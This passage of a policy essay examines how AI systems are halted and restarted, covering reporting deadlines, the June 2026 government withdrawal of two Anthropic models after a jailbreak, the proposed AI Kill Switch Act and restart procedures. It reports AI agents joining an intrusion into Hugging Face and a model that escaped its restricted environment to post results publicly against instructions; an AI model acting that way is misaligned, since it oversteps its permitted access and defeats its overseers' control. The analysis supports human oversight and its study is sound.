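| Deadline | Where and when it applies | Actions at 160 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | California and New York, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 3,800 |
| 2 days | EU, for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 7,700 |
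| 72 hours | New York, other critical safety incidents | 11,500 |
| 10 days | EU, when someone has died | 38,400 |
| 15 days | California, other critical safety incidents; EU, other serious incidents | 57,600 |

(The EU deadlines in the table are those for high-risk systems, so they too will have little effect before December 2027.)

A report on the fifteenth day would have arrived more than ten days after the intrusion ended. An outside investigation that Perez cites found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of the agents joined the attack. Even the 24-hour deadline is 32 times as long as Knight Capital's 45 minutes of faulty trading.

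A company also cannot report what it has not noticed, so a shorter legal deadline would not have shortened the eleven and a half days before OpenAI's alert.

Reports are still useful because an authority that receives two similar ones may spot a fault in a shared model before either company does. But both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws, and California publishes only an anonymous annual summary. Another company using the same model might not hear of the fault for a year. The states should send deployers urgent warnings without waiting for the summary, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker.

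### What a power measured in days can do

Slow powers suit slow harms. Courts used COMPAS for years, so an order that took three weeks would still have prevented most of the harm from its errors. Of the 506 incidents in which authority was missing, 493 involved economic, societal or informational harm, some of which builds up gradually. (Deepfakes are an exception, since they can spread within hours.)

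An authority can also keep a system stopped. A company that halts its own system loses money every day it is off and may restart it too soon, as Waymo seems to have done with its freeway rides before California banned them. Suppose the payment company restarts its agent every working day without finding the fault, and loses $300,000 each time before stopping it again. An order on the fifteenth working day would come after $4.5 million in losses, but would prevent further ones.

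Authorities can also remove a whole class of systems from use, including those whose deployers have not noticed the fault. Aviation regulators, for example, could ground every Boeing 737 MAX, which no single airline could have done.

These powers don't help in the first few minutes. In cases involving agents or physical harm, there was usually no means of stopping the system, so even an instant order would have achieved little. The law can do more by requiring companies to build those means beforehand. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of certain large models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Perez would require whoever controls each of the six places where an agent can be halted to maintain the capacity to halt it. The EU's stop-button rule is the nearest existing equivalent. It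 would do more to limit fast harms than any of the powers that took effect in August 2026, so it was the wrong part of the Act to postpone.

Until such rules apply, the first halt depends on the people who run the system and the controls they have chosen to build. The payment company should put the relevant authority on its emergency call list, below the bank, the provider and the cloud company. It should also name someone other than the person stopping the agent to file any legally required report.

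## Limits on a government's emergency power to halt AI

No US federal law was written to let an agency halt an AI model in an emergency. But in June 2026, the government got two models withdrawn from all users within about nine hours by treating access to them as an export.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against being used this way. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to selected organisations that wanted to find flaws before attackers did.

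Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive then mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. Times in the timeline below are US Eastern.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials about the jailbreak |
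| 12 June, 13:00 | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 17:21 | A letter from the Commerce Department arrives |
| 12 June, about 22:00 | Both models are offline for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

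Accounts of the afternoon differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company source recalls that the caller mentioned a "national security threat" but gave no details. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic let the 90 minutes pass. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, and the company complied in under five hours.

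The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, American citizens lost access too. Bove reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that Mythos 5 came back first, for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

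### What the two sides argued

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, made the government's case publicly. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that the government did not restrict other companies' models because none matched Mythos.

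Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew every model that had a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release a model.

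Later tests supported Anthropic's account of what the jailbreak had produced. In one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could do the same, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Katie Moussouris, an outside security specialist, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

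These tests cover only what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, and a determined attacker might have got more. Because the model's safeguards were bypassed within three days of its release, officials had some reason to fear that a more serious bypass would soon follow. By 30 June, though, nobody had found a jailbreak that gave general access to the model's hacking abilities.

### Whether the order was proportionate

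Preventing cyberattacks is a legitimate aim, but the administration was also feuding with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that in February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Rozenshtein notes that the defence secretary publicly celebrated the June order. Outsiders cannot tell whether the feud affected the June decision, and the government added to suspicion by not publishing its reasons.

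The order did little against the jailbreak that Amazon had found, if attackers could get the same help from other models. It could still help against a worse jailbreak of Fable 5 that nobody had found yet. This argument does not apply to Mythos 5, whose users already had permission to look for software flaws. Officials also worried about Mythos because they suspected that a South Korean telecoms company with access to it had ties to China. But a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off one telecoms company when the government asked.

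The dispute ended with a milder measure. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, but it also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. This took about two weeks, so it was not an option on 12 June. A reasonable stopgap would have been to send every request about software security to the older model. Programmers would have complained, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5.

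An order that named a dangerous ability would also have been much narrower than one that named a group of people.

On the evidence made public, the order therefore fails the test. It was broader than necessary for Fable 5 and did little good for Mythos 5. The government could easily have defended halting Fable's security work for a few days while specialists checked Amazon's report.

### Executive Order 14409 and export law

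Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule out such a measure. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The R Street Institute calls the June directive "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed".

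The criticism of the policy is fair, but the wording of the executive order is weaker than the criticism suggests. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. Neither section stops an agency from restricting a model under another law.

Commerce relied on two existing powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce used the second power, which was written for particular countries, to restrict people from every country.

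It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the model stays on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions in which Commerce treated remote access to cloud software as outside export law. Rozenshtein at first found the legal framework "facially plausible", but wrote this the day before Bloomberg published the letter. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls itself a week later.

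Export law appealed to officials because it is quick. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by writing privately to one company. It normally uses such letters for cases such as chip sales to China, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that they often come before broader public rules. A private letter is suitable for restricting a shipment of chips, but not for halting a service used by millions of people, who need to know why it has stopped and when it will return.

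The voluntary scheme has the opposite weakness. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, but after June they may not feel free to decline. The Center for American Progress calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only, because developers have seen what the Commerce Department can do to them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

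Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would create a dedicated emergency power to halt AI. The table summarises its provisions.

| Subject | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at cloud prices |
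| Companies covered | Those that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before |
| Required capabilities | Stop the model's output, end user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down |
| Trigger | The system resists a lawful shutdown, hides its actions from monitoring, escapes control, or unintentionally causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage |
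| Who may order a halt | The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Reporting | The company reports an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it |
| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order |
| Review | The company may petition the Secretary within 48 hours and the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days |
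| Expiry | None |

A company that receives an order must also preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or similar check. This verification requirement is good because a company can easily believe it has stopped everything when it has not.

The bill defines losing control very broadly, as any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It gives examples, such as a system that obtains its own model weights (the numbers that make up a model) without permission. But it sets no minimum level of harm, so a chatbot that flattered its users when its developer wanted it to be candid might qualify.

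In another respect, the trigger is too narrow. The Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred", so a danger that has not yet led to one does not qualify. The jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably not have qualified either, since a person was misusing the model and nobody had reported any harm. Commerce could still have used export law, which the bill does not change. If Congress wants the new safeguards to matter, it should make the new Act the only way to order an emergency halt to a commercial model.

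The bill also excuses violations caused by a technical defect if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed in an emergency could therefore avoid a penalty by repairing it a few weeks later. Congress should limit this excuse to defects that a company finds in its own drills, which would give companies a reason to run drills.

The maximum penalty will deter companies with lower revenue more than those with higher revenue. A company that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it could hardly afford a fine of $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that earned $50 billion a year would take in $137 million a day and could pay the fine for some time. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, but that takes longer.

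At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it, though Lieu will be part of the leadership that sets the House's agenda.

### Applying the bill to the Hugging Face breach

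The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. But the bill might not cover that breach, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". In a statement quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), OpenAI said the incident occurred "during an internal evaluation". One of the models was also unreleased, so OpenAI was not yet offering it to anyone or earning money from it.

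Homeland Security could point out that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. The agents also used a model that OpenAI had already released. But a company could contest both points in court, and an emergency power should not depend on the department winning that argument.

Some exclusion for testing is necessary. Developers test whether they can provoke models into hiding their actions or resisting shutdown, and they would test less if every success counted as an incident. The exclusion should end once a system reaches a computer or account outside the test, and the bill should cover even unreleased models from that point.

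Even with these changes, the bill would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. The 15-day reporting period would have started with OpenAI's alert of 19 July, so the report would have been due on 3 August, three weeks after the agents' last recorded action there. An order could still have been useful afterwards, because the required check might have found the workload that OpenAI overlooked in its first shutdown.

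### California's SB 1047

California's vetoed bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a shutdown capability in place before they began training such a model. It would have had to cover the training itself and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

SB 1047 dealt more directly than the federal AI Kill Switch Act with the harm a shutdown can cause. It would have required developers to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when carrying out a full shutdown. The federal bill requires Homeland Security to consider that risk when it writes its general rules, but when it issues an order, the action must only be proportionate to the incident. An order could therefore meet that requirement and still shut down a hospital's software without anyone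 having considered the effect on the hospital.

SB 1047 would have required developers to weigh the disruption a shutdown could cause. A company that didn't want to stop could have used that duty as an excuse, since almost any popular model is used in some hospital or power company. The duty works better when the person ordering the halt has no revenue at stake.

SB 1047 would not have let any agency order a halt directly, although the state's attorney general could have asked a court for one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. The federal bill has the same weakness, but partly makes up for it by having Homeland Security revise the definitions every year based on what systems can do.

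### Why governments need the power, and why it is dangerous

Companies profit from keeping their models running and do not pay for all the harm those models cause. Competition also gives them a reason to wait before halting a model. If two providers discover the same dangerous fault in their models and only one withdraws its model, its customers may move to the other and never return. An order that binds both providers removes that reason to wait, and only a government can issue one. The voluntary coalition against the Conficker worm could not force any of its members to act.

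In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The June order provided little of this benefit because it applied to only one company. Anthropic lost its best models as it was preparing to sell shares to the public, while its competitors kept theirs. Bove suggests that the risk of another shutdown could hurt the sale. The threat of another order may also be enough to make companies do what the government wants. One person familiar with the events told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House".

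Such pressure could improve safety, but a president could equally use it to stop a chatbot from criticising the government. Requiring an order to cover every model with the same fault would help prevent this, because an official with a grudge against one company would have to halt its competitors' models too.

A mistaken order also does far more damage than a mistaken halt by one deployer. If 2,000 companies ran payment agents on the same model and each lost $50,000 when it stopped, the order would cost them $100 million. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about business continuity. In June, Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a company that had already tested its agent on an older one could switch to it. Foreign customers face a further risk because they depend on a government they cannot vote out. Axios' *The hidden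 risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) says the message they received was not to build their future on American AI.

If officials could turn off a model directly, anyone who broke into their systems could too. The AI Kill Switch Act sensibly leaves the controls with the company, which receives an order and carries it out. The company still needs a way to check that the order is genuine, especially if it comes by phone, as the first demand in June did.

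Officials also need information about a model to judge whether to halt it, but the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

### How older laws limit emergency orders

American workplace inspectors generally cannot close a dangerous workplace. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an inspector who finds an imminent danger warns the workers and the employer and recommends that the Secretary of Labor ask a federal court for an order. If the court acts before hearing from the employer, its order lasts no more than five days.

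Under the US Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, a mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order people out of the affected area immediately, without waiting for a court, because the delay could kill them. The order must describe the danger in detail and identify the area, and it lasts until an inspector finds that the danger has gone.

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue an order that takes effect at once when pollution threatens public health and a lawsuit would take too long. The order expires after 60 days unless the agency goes to court, in which case it continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court allows. The government therefore has to justify continuing the order, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act the company has to sue to end it.

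A sixty-day deadline for the government to defend a halt would be too long for an AI model. The June halt lasted less than a third of that time, so it would have ended before the government had to defend it.

The 2010 drilling moratorium shows that courts can block a government's emergency order and that the government can get around the ruling. Within four weeks, a federal judge blocked the moratorium, which covered 33 wells, as too broad. Less than three weeks later, the Department of the Interior issued a new one, defined by drilling equipment instead of water depth, and lifted it in October before any court had struck it down. A law on halting AI should therefore bar the government from repeating an order on the same evidence once a court has rejected it.

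### A better emergency power

The table compares the June order and the AI Kill Switch Act with a rule that borrows from these older laws.

| Safeguard | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | None published | A report to Congress, with no deadline | Evidence to the company with the order, and a public summary within three days |
| Narrow scope | All foreign nationals, and in practice everyone | Proportionate to the incident | The narrowest measure that contains the danger, after weighing the harm to dependent services |
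| Expiry | None announced | None | Seven days, unless the government applies to a court |
| Prompt review | An ordinary lawsuit | A petition that fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days | A court ruling within 14 days of the government's application, or the order lapses |
| Conditions for resumption | None announced | None | A test named in the order, with a result within two days of the company submitting its fix |

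The expiry date matters most, because a government can justify a short halt on much weaker evidence than a long one. Suppose a needless halt would cost $100 million, and a real flaw would give attackers a 10% chance of doing $10 billion of damage during the week it takes to check. If the flaw were real, waiting would cost an average of $1 billion. The government should therefore halt the model before checking if the chance of a real flaw exceeds about 9%, even though ten out of eleven halts ordered at that threshold would prove needless.

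The check should be complete after a week. If each further day costs customers $10 million, and a real flaw would do an average of $143 million of damage a day, the halt is worth continuing only while the chance of a real flaw is above about 7%. If the check found nothing beyond what weaker models can do, that chance would probably be well below 7%. Without an expiry date, the halt may continue just because no official wants to be responsible for ending it.

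Seven days seems long enough. Anthropic claimed on the first evening to have reproduced the results with other models, and independent specialists could have tested that claim within days. The specialists should not work for the department that issued the order. That would exclude the government's main team for testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department.

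The bill gives a company 48 hours to petition against an order and the Secretary five days to answer, for a total of one week. If the Secretary does not answer, the petition fails and the order stands. Congress could improve the bill considerably by reversing that rule, so that the order lapses if the Secretary does not answer.

Publishing the reasons for a halt could teach attackers how to use the flaw. Officials can leave the method out of the public summary and still state which ability is dangerous, how they know, and why a narrower halt would not be enough. A judge can see the rest in private.

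The conditions for resuming a halted system have to be achievable. In June, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, although many specialists told reporters that no such safeguards exist. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that a rule requiring perfect control may be incompatible with having useful models at all. Anthropic would have known what to build if the condition had been, for example, to block the reported technique in 99% of an independent team's attempts.

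These safeguards would make an emergency order slightly slower to prepare, because someone has to write down the evidence. That small delay is acceptable, since the power takes hours to work anyway. In June, nine hours passed between the phone call and the withdrawal. If the payment company's agent were losing $10,000 a minute, a wait that long would cost the company $5.4 million.

### The November 2026 lawsuit

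On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI business of SpaceX from developing or deploying new AI models. As Swenson reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. The groups also rely on warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could do catastrophic harm.

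Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the nonprofits' lawsuit calls unlawful include using AI systems to improve themselves and developing superintelligence. By 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

The groups must first show that the companies' conduct caused them to lose money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, and California's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in 2023. They must then persuade a judge that a law against unfair business practices covers developing a technology that no statute forbids. This will be difficult, and the judge may well prefer to leave the question to Congress.

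A lawsuit of this kind can easily take years. The groups could ask for a temporary order while the case continues, but a judge would weigh the harm to the companies and their customers against a danger whose size experts dispute. The groups seek a remedy concerning new models, so even if they won completely, every agent now in use might keep running.

The slower process has advantages for a decision this large. Both sides can test the evidence, the companies may have to hand over internal documents, and the judge has to give reasons that a higher court can review. One order could also bind all five developers, so none would lose customers to another by stopping, though it would not bind their foreign competitors.

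## Restarting, reviewing and rehearsing

Halting an AI system stops the damage but doesn't repair anything. Somebody still has to decide when the system may run again, and a mistake in that decision can bring the harm back.

### Why fewer people should be able to restart a system than to stop it

Any clerk at the payment company may freeze payments because a delay in stopping them is expensive, but restarting is rarely as urgent. During the halt, staff can pay the most pressing bills by hand and collect evidence they had no time to gather during the emergency. The company can therefore leave the restart to whoever confirms the halt, either the payments supervisor for a freeze or the finance director for a full pause.

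The director has a reason to hurry, since late fees come out of the department's budget. Before the director may end a pause, an engineer who did not write the fix should have to sign a statement that it passed its tests.

Limiting who may restart a system does harm when the limit covers trivial halts. A frozen payment system costs about $67 a minute. If only the director could lift a freeze and took 40 minutes to reach, each false alarm would cost another $2,680, and 100 false alarms in a year would cost another $268,000.

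A full pause can also last too long. Everyone notices when a manager restarts a faulty agent, but an extra week of late fees seems to be nobody's fault. Suppose another day of checking costs $20,000, and restarting with the fault still present would lose $300,000 before someone stopped the agent again. Another day is worth its cost if

*r × f × $300,000 > $20,000*

where *r* is the chance that the fault remains and *f* is the chance that a day's checking would find it. If the check is sure to find the fault, the company should keep checking while *r* is above about 7%. If it would find the fault only half the time, the threshold is 13%. If nobody can think of anything else to check, *f* is zero and waiting achieves nothing.

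Restarting at a tenth of the normal payment rate cuts the possible loss to $30,000, which raises the first threshold from 7% to 67%. A slow restart can therefore be sensible even while staff have serious doubts.

### The return of the Boeing 737 MAX

The first 737 MAX crash, near Jakarta in October 2018, killed 189 people. The US regulator, the FAA, let the aircraft keep flying but ordered pilots to use a revised emergency procedure. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Three days later, satellite data and wreckage indicated a "potential causal link" between the crashes (FAA, 2020), and the FAA grounded the fleet that day. The possible link was enough to justify grounding the aircraft, but not enough to work out how to make them safe.

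The FAA worked with Boeing, airlines, foreign regulators and independent panels to identify seven problems. The central one was MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air.

| Problem | Fix | Equivalent for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS trusted a single sensor | It compares two, and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | Check new bank details against a second source |
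| It could push the nose down again five seconds after the pilot corrected it | One push per event | No automatic retry after a clerk cancels a payment |
| Repeated pushes could overpower the pilot | A limit on the total movement | A payment cap that the bank enforces |
| Crews could not cope with the failure and its many effects in the cockpit | Eight new or revised procedures, and more training | Written instructions for each alarm |
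| A warning that the sensors disagreed worked only with an optional display | The warning works on every aircraft | Alerts that reach every shift and subsidiary |
| A very rare computer failure required a quick response from the pilot | A monitor that shuts down wrong commands | A separate monitor that can freeze payments |
| A repair shop had miscalibrated a sensor, and nobody noticed | An independent check after repairs | A second person tests every change |

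The rare computer failure had not caused either crash. Engineers found it, along with wires that ran too close together, because the FAA had them examine the surrounding systems too. The FAA required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly a pilot carried out an emergency procedure, although its own order of November 2018 had relied on that.

The FAA kept all the compliance decisions on the MCAS changes for its own staff, who spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. Outside checks also mattered, because the FAA had approved the faulty design. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), a board of experts from NASA, the US Air Force, the FAA and elsewhere reviewed the fixes. The experts had not worked on the original approval. Crews from four airlines tested the workload, and regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped evaluate the new training.

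The head of the FAA, Steve Dickson, took the training, flew the aircraft for two hours, and signed the order that ended the grounding on 18 November 2020. A two-hour flight could reveal little about a rare fault, but his involvement made clear who was answerable for the decision. After the order, each aircraft still stayed on the ground until its owner had installed the changes and tested both sensors, and American airline pilots had to complete the training before flying it. Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, calls the 20-month grounding the longest of any jetliner in US history.

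### The Boeing 787, which returned without a known cause

The Boeing 787 returned to service much sooner. On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a parked 787 in Boston. Nine days later, another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after its main battery failed. The FAA grounded the American fleet that day. According to International Airport Review's *FAA statement* (2013), operators had to show that the batteries were safe before the planes could fly again.

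The Boeing 787 grounding ended after 100 days, although neither American nor Japanese investigators had found the cause of the battery failures. The FAA (2013) relied on three layers of protection. Boeing made each cell less likely to fail, insulated the cells so that a failure would be less likely to spread, and sealed the battery in a steel enclosure with a duct to the outside, which should protect the aircraft whatever starts a fire. The FAA did not invite public comment before approving these changes, citing the "significant economic burden" of the grounding, but it did so for the 737 MAX changes.

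Waiting for investigators to establish the cause of the battery failures would have kept the 787 grounded for another year and a half. *Japan Fails To Isolate Cause of 787 Battery Meltdown* (AIN, 2014) reports that Japan's final report, published in September 2014, reached no firm conclusion. That November, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed a short circuit inside one cell of the battery that failed in Boston. It also warned that cells could overheat even after Boeing's changes, according to *Probe blames Boeing and FAA for 787 Dreamliner battery fire* (Los Angeles Times, 2014). A cell had apparently already done so in a parked 787 in Tokyo in January 2014, and *B788, Boston MA USA, 2013* records that the leak was contained as intended.

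One contained leak is encouraging but thin evidence, and the battery's history gives reason to distrust a maker's estimates. According to NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing had expected a cell to vent about once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in under 52,000 hours, more than 380 times the expected rate.

A company can reasonably restart a system without knowing the cause of a fault if the fault can cause harm through only one route, and somebody can block that route and test the block. No enclosure could have contained the harm from a 737 MAX that kept pushing its nose down. If the payment agent picks the wrong suppliers for unknown reasons, having a person approve every payment would prevent most of the harm. But approvals would not protect suppliers' data if the agent may also be sending it to strangers.

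### What holds a stopped system in place

The oil train that destroyed the centre of Lac-Mégantic in July 2013 had been parked for about two hours before it rolled away. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, the engineer set seven hand brakes, although the company's rules called for at least nine and the train needed between 17 and 26. The train seemed secure because he tested the hand brakes with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test could not show whether the hand brakes would hold by themselves.

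When the lead locomotive caught fire, the company could not reach an employee who knew locomotives, so it sent a track foreman instead. The foreman and the firefighters discussed the train with a traffic controller and left it with every engine off. Nobody started another locomotive to keep the air brakes supplied. The pressure fell by only about one pound per square inch a minute, too slowly to set off the automatic brakes, which respond to a drop in pressure. The train began to move about 59 minutes after they left, according to an analysis by the Transportation Safety Board of Canada.

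The locomotives were still not secure after the crash. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* describes how they broke away and stopped on a slope beyond the town. An hour and a half later, some of them rolled back towards the town, and officials then tightened the hand brakes.

A stopped agent can look secure even when it could start again, so staff need a list of what is keeping it stopped and how each of those things could fail.

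| What seems to hold the agent | How it can give way | A firmer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have shut down its program | The server restarts failed programs by itself, or a payment run starts at midnight | Disable automatic restarts and scheduled tasks |
| Staff have suspended its password | Credentials that it passed to other agents still work | Cancel every credential derived from the first |
| The main agent has stopped | Agents that it started carry on | Give each of them a time limit |
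| The bank has frozen payments | The freeze expires, or a clerk has it lifted for one urgent bill | Let only a named person lift it, and pay urgent bills from another account |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a revocation system that extends to the credentials of subordinate agents, and software from the chip maker NVIDIA that issues new credentials at each restart and invalidates the old ones. This is a sound precaution, because reactivating the old credentials would also let any forgotten copy of the agent work again.

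*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that a main agent pass on the order to stop, and that subordinate agents shut down by themselves after a set time. The time limit is more dependable, since it works even if the main agent crashes before sending the order.

### A restart procedure for an AI system

Perez finds that none of the 40 AI instruments in his survey gives a complete account of what to preserve after a halt or when operation may resume. A company has to write its own procedure. For the payment agent, it could run as follows:

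1. Secure the agent against everything on the list above, and post a notice saying who may change what.
2. Preserve the logs, instructions, settings and exact model version. The provider may update the model in the meantime, and tests on the new version might not reproduce the fault.
3. Find the cause, or show that the harm has only one way out.
4. Fix the fault, and look for similar ones nearby.
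5. Have someone who did not write the fix test it.
6. Return the agent to service in stages.
7. Watch it more closely than before, and let any employee send it back a stage.

OpenAI followed much of this sequence in 2026 with a model built to work for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident in which the model was told to post some results only on the company's internal chat, but spent an hour finding a hole in its restricted environment and posted them on a public website. After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal access. It built tests from the failures, retrained the model, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It then replayed some of the old cases, restored limited access, and later tuned the safeguards to interrupt less often.

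Building tests from real failures is a good idea, but the evidence for the restart had gaps. OpenAI replayed only a small set of cases and judged the results itself. It rated everything the new safeguards missed as low in severity, including a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on that machine if it hadn't timed out before running. A reviewer should grade an action by what it would have done, because a similar command may not time out.

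Replays also need to be run several times, because a model can respond differently each time. If the payment agent repeats its mistake half the time, one clean run is weak evidence, but the chance of ten clean runs in a row is less than one in a thousand.

Rare faults take far more tests to rule out. As a rule of thumb, ruling out a fault that occurs once in *n* cases, with 95% confidence, takes about 3*n* cases without a failure. The agent produces a bad batch once in 10,000, so the company would need 30,000 clean batches. That would take 111 days of live work, but the company can instead run last year's 100,000 batches through the agent with its payment tools disconnected. Old invoices won't include new kinds of fraud that appear next month, so the agent should still return to work gradually, as Anthropic's models did in June and July 2026.

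| Stage | What the agent may do | Most it could lose in 30 minutes | When it moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Process old batches, with no access to payments | Nothing | After 30,000 batches without the fault |
| Approval | Prepare payments for a clerk to approve | Whatever the clerk misses | After a week with no unexplained mismatch |
| Slow running | Pay known suppliers, up to $1,000 a minute | $30,000 | After a month that includes a quarter-end |
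| Normal running | Pay all suppliers, up to $10,000 a minute | $300,000 | – |

### Reviewing every halt, including the needless ones

Someone who neither ordered nor confirmed the halt should review it within a week. The reviewer has to establish whether the evidence met the trigger, whether a narrower measure would have worked, and how long each stage took. The reviewer should also establish whether the fault was real, mainly to help decide what to change.

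| | The fault was real | Nothing was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger was met | Keep the trigger and look for lost minutes | The person acted correctly; add the case to the alarm's record |
| The trigger was not met | Consider a new trigger for whatever the person noticed | Explain the trigger again, unless the person acted in bad faith |

Accident investigators have long kept reviews separate from punishment. Neither the NTSB nor the Canadian board assigns blame, and US law bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages. Without such protection, a supervisor who took ten minutes to find the right screen has an incentive to report that it took two. The company should likewise handle discipline for misuse separately.

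Knowing the outcome also distorts reviewers' judgement, so they should first see only what was on the supervisor's screen and write down what they would have done. If most of them would also have paused the agent, the company should improve the trigger rather than correct the supervisor.

Reviews provide better estimates for setting the threshold for pausing the agent. The 25% threshold assumes that a false stop costs $50,000 and a check takes 15 minutes. If reviews show that false stops cost $20,000, the threshold drops to about 12%. If they show instead that checks take 25 minutes, it drops from 25% to about 17%. Any new threshold should apply only to later halts.

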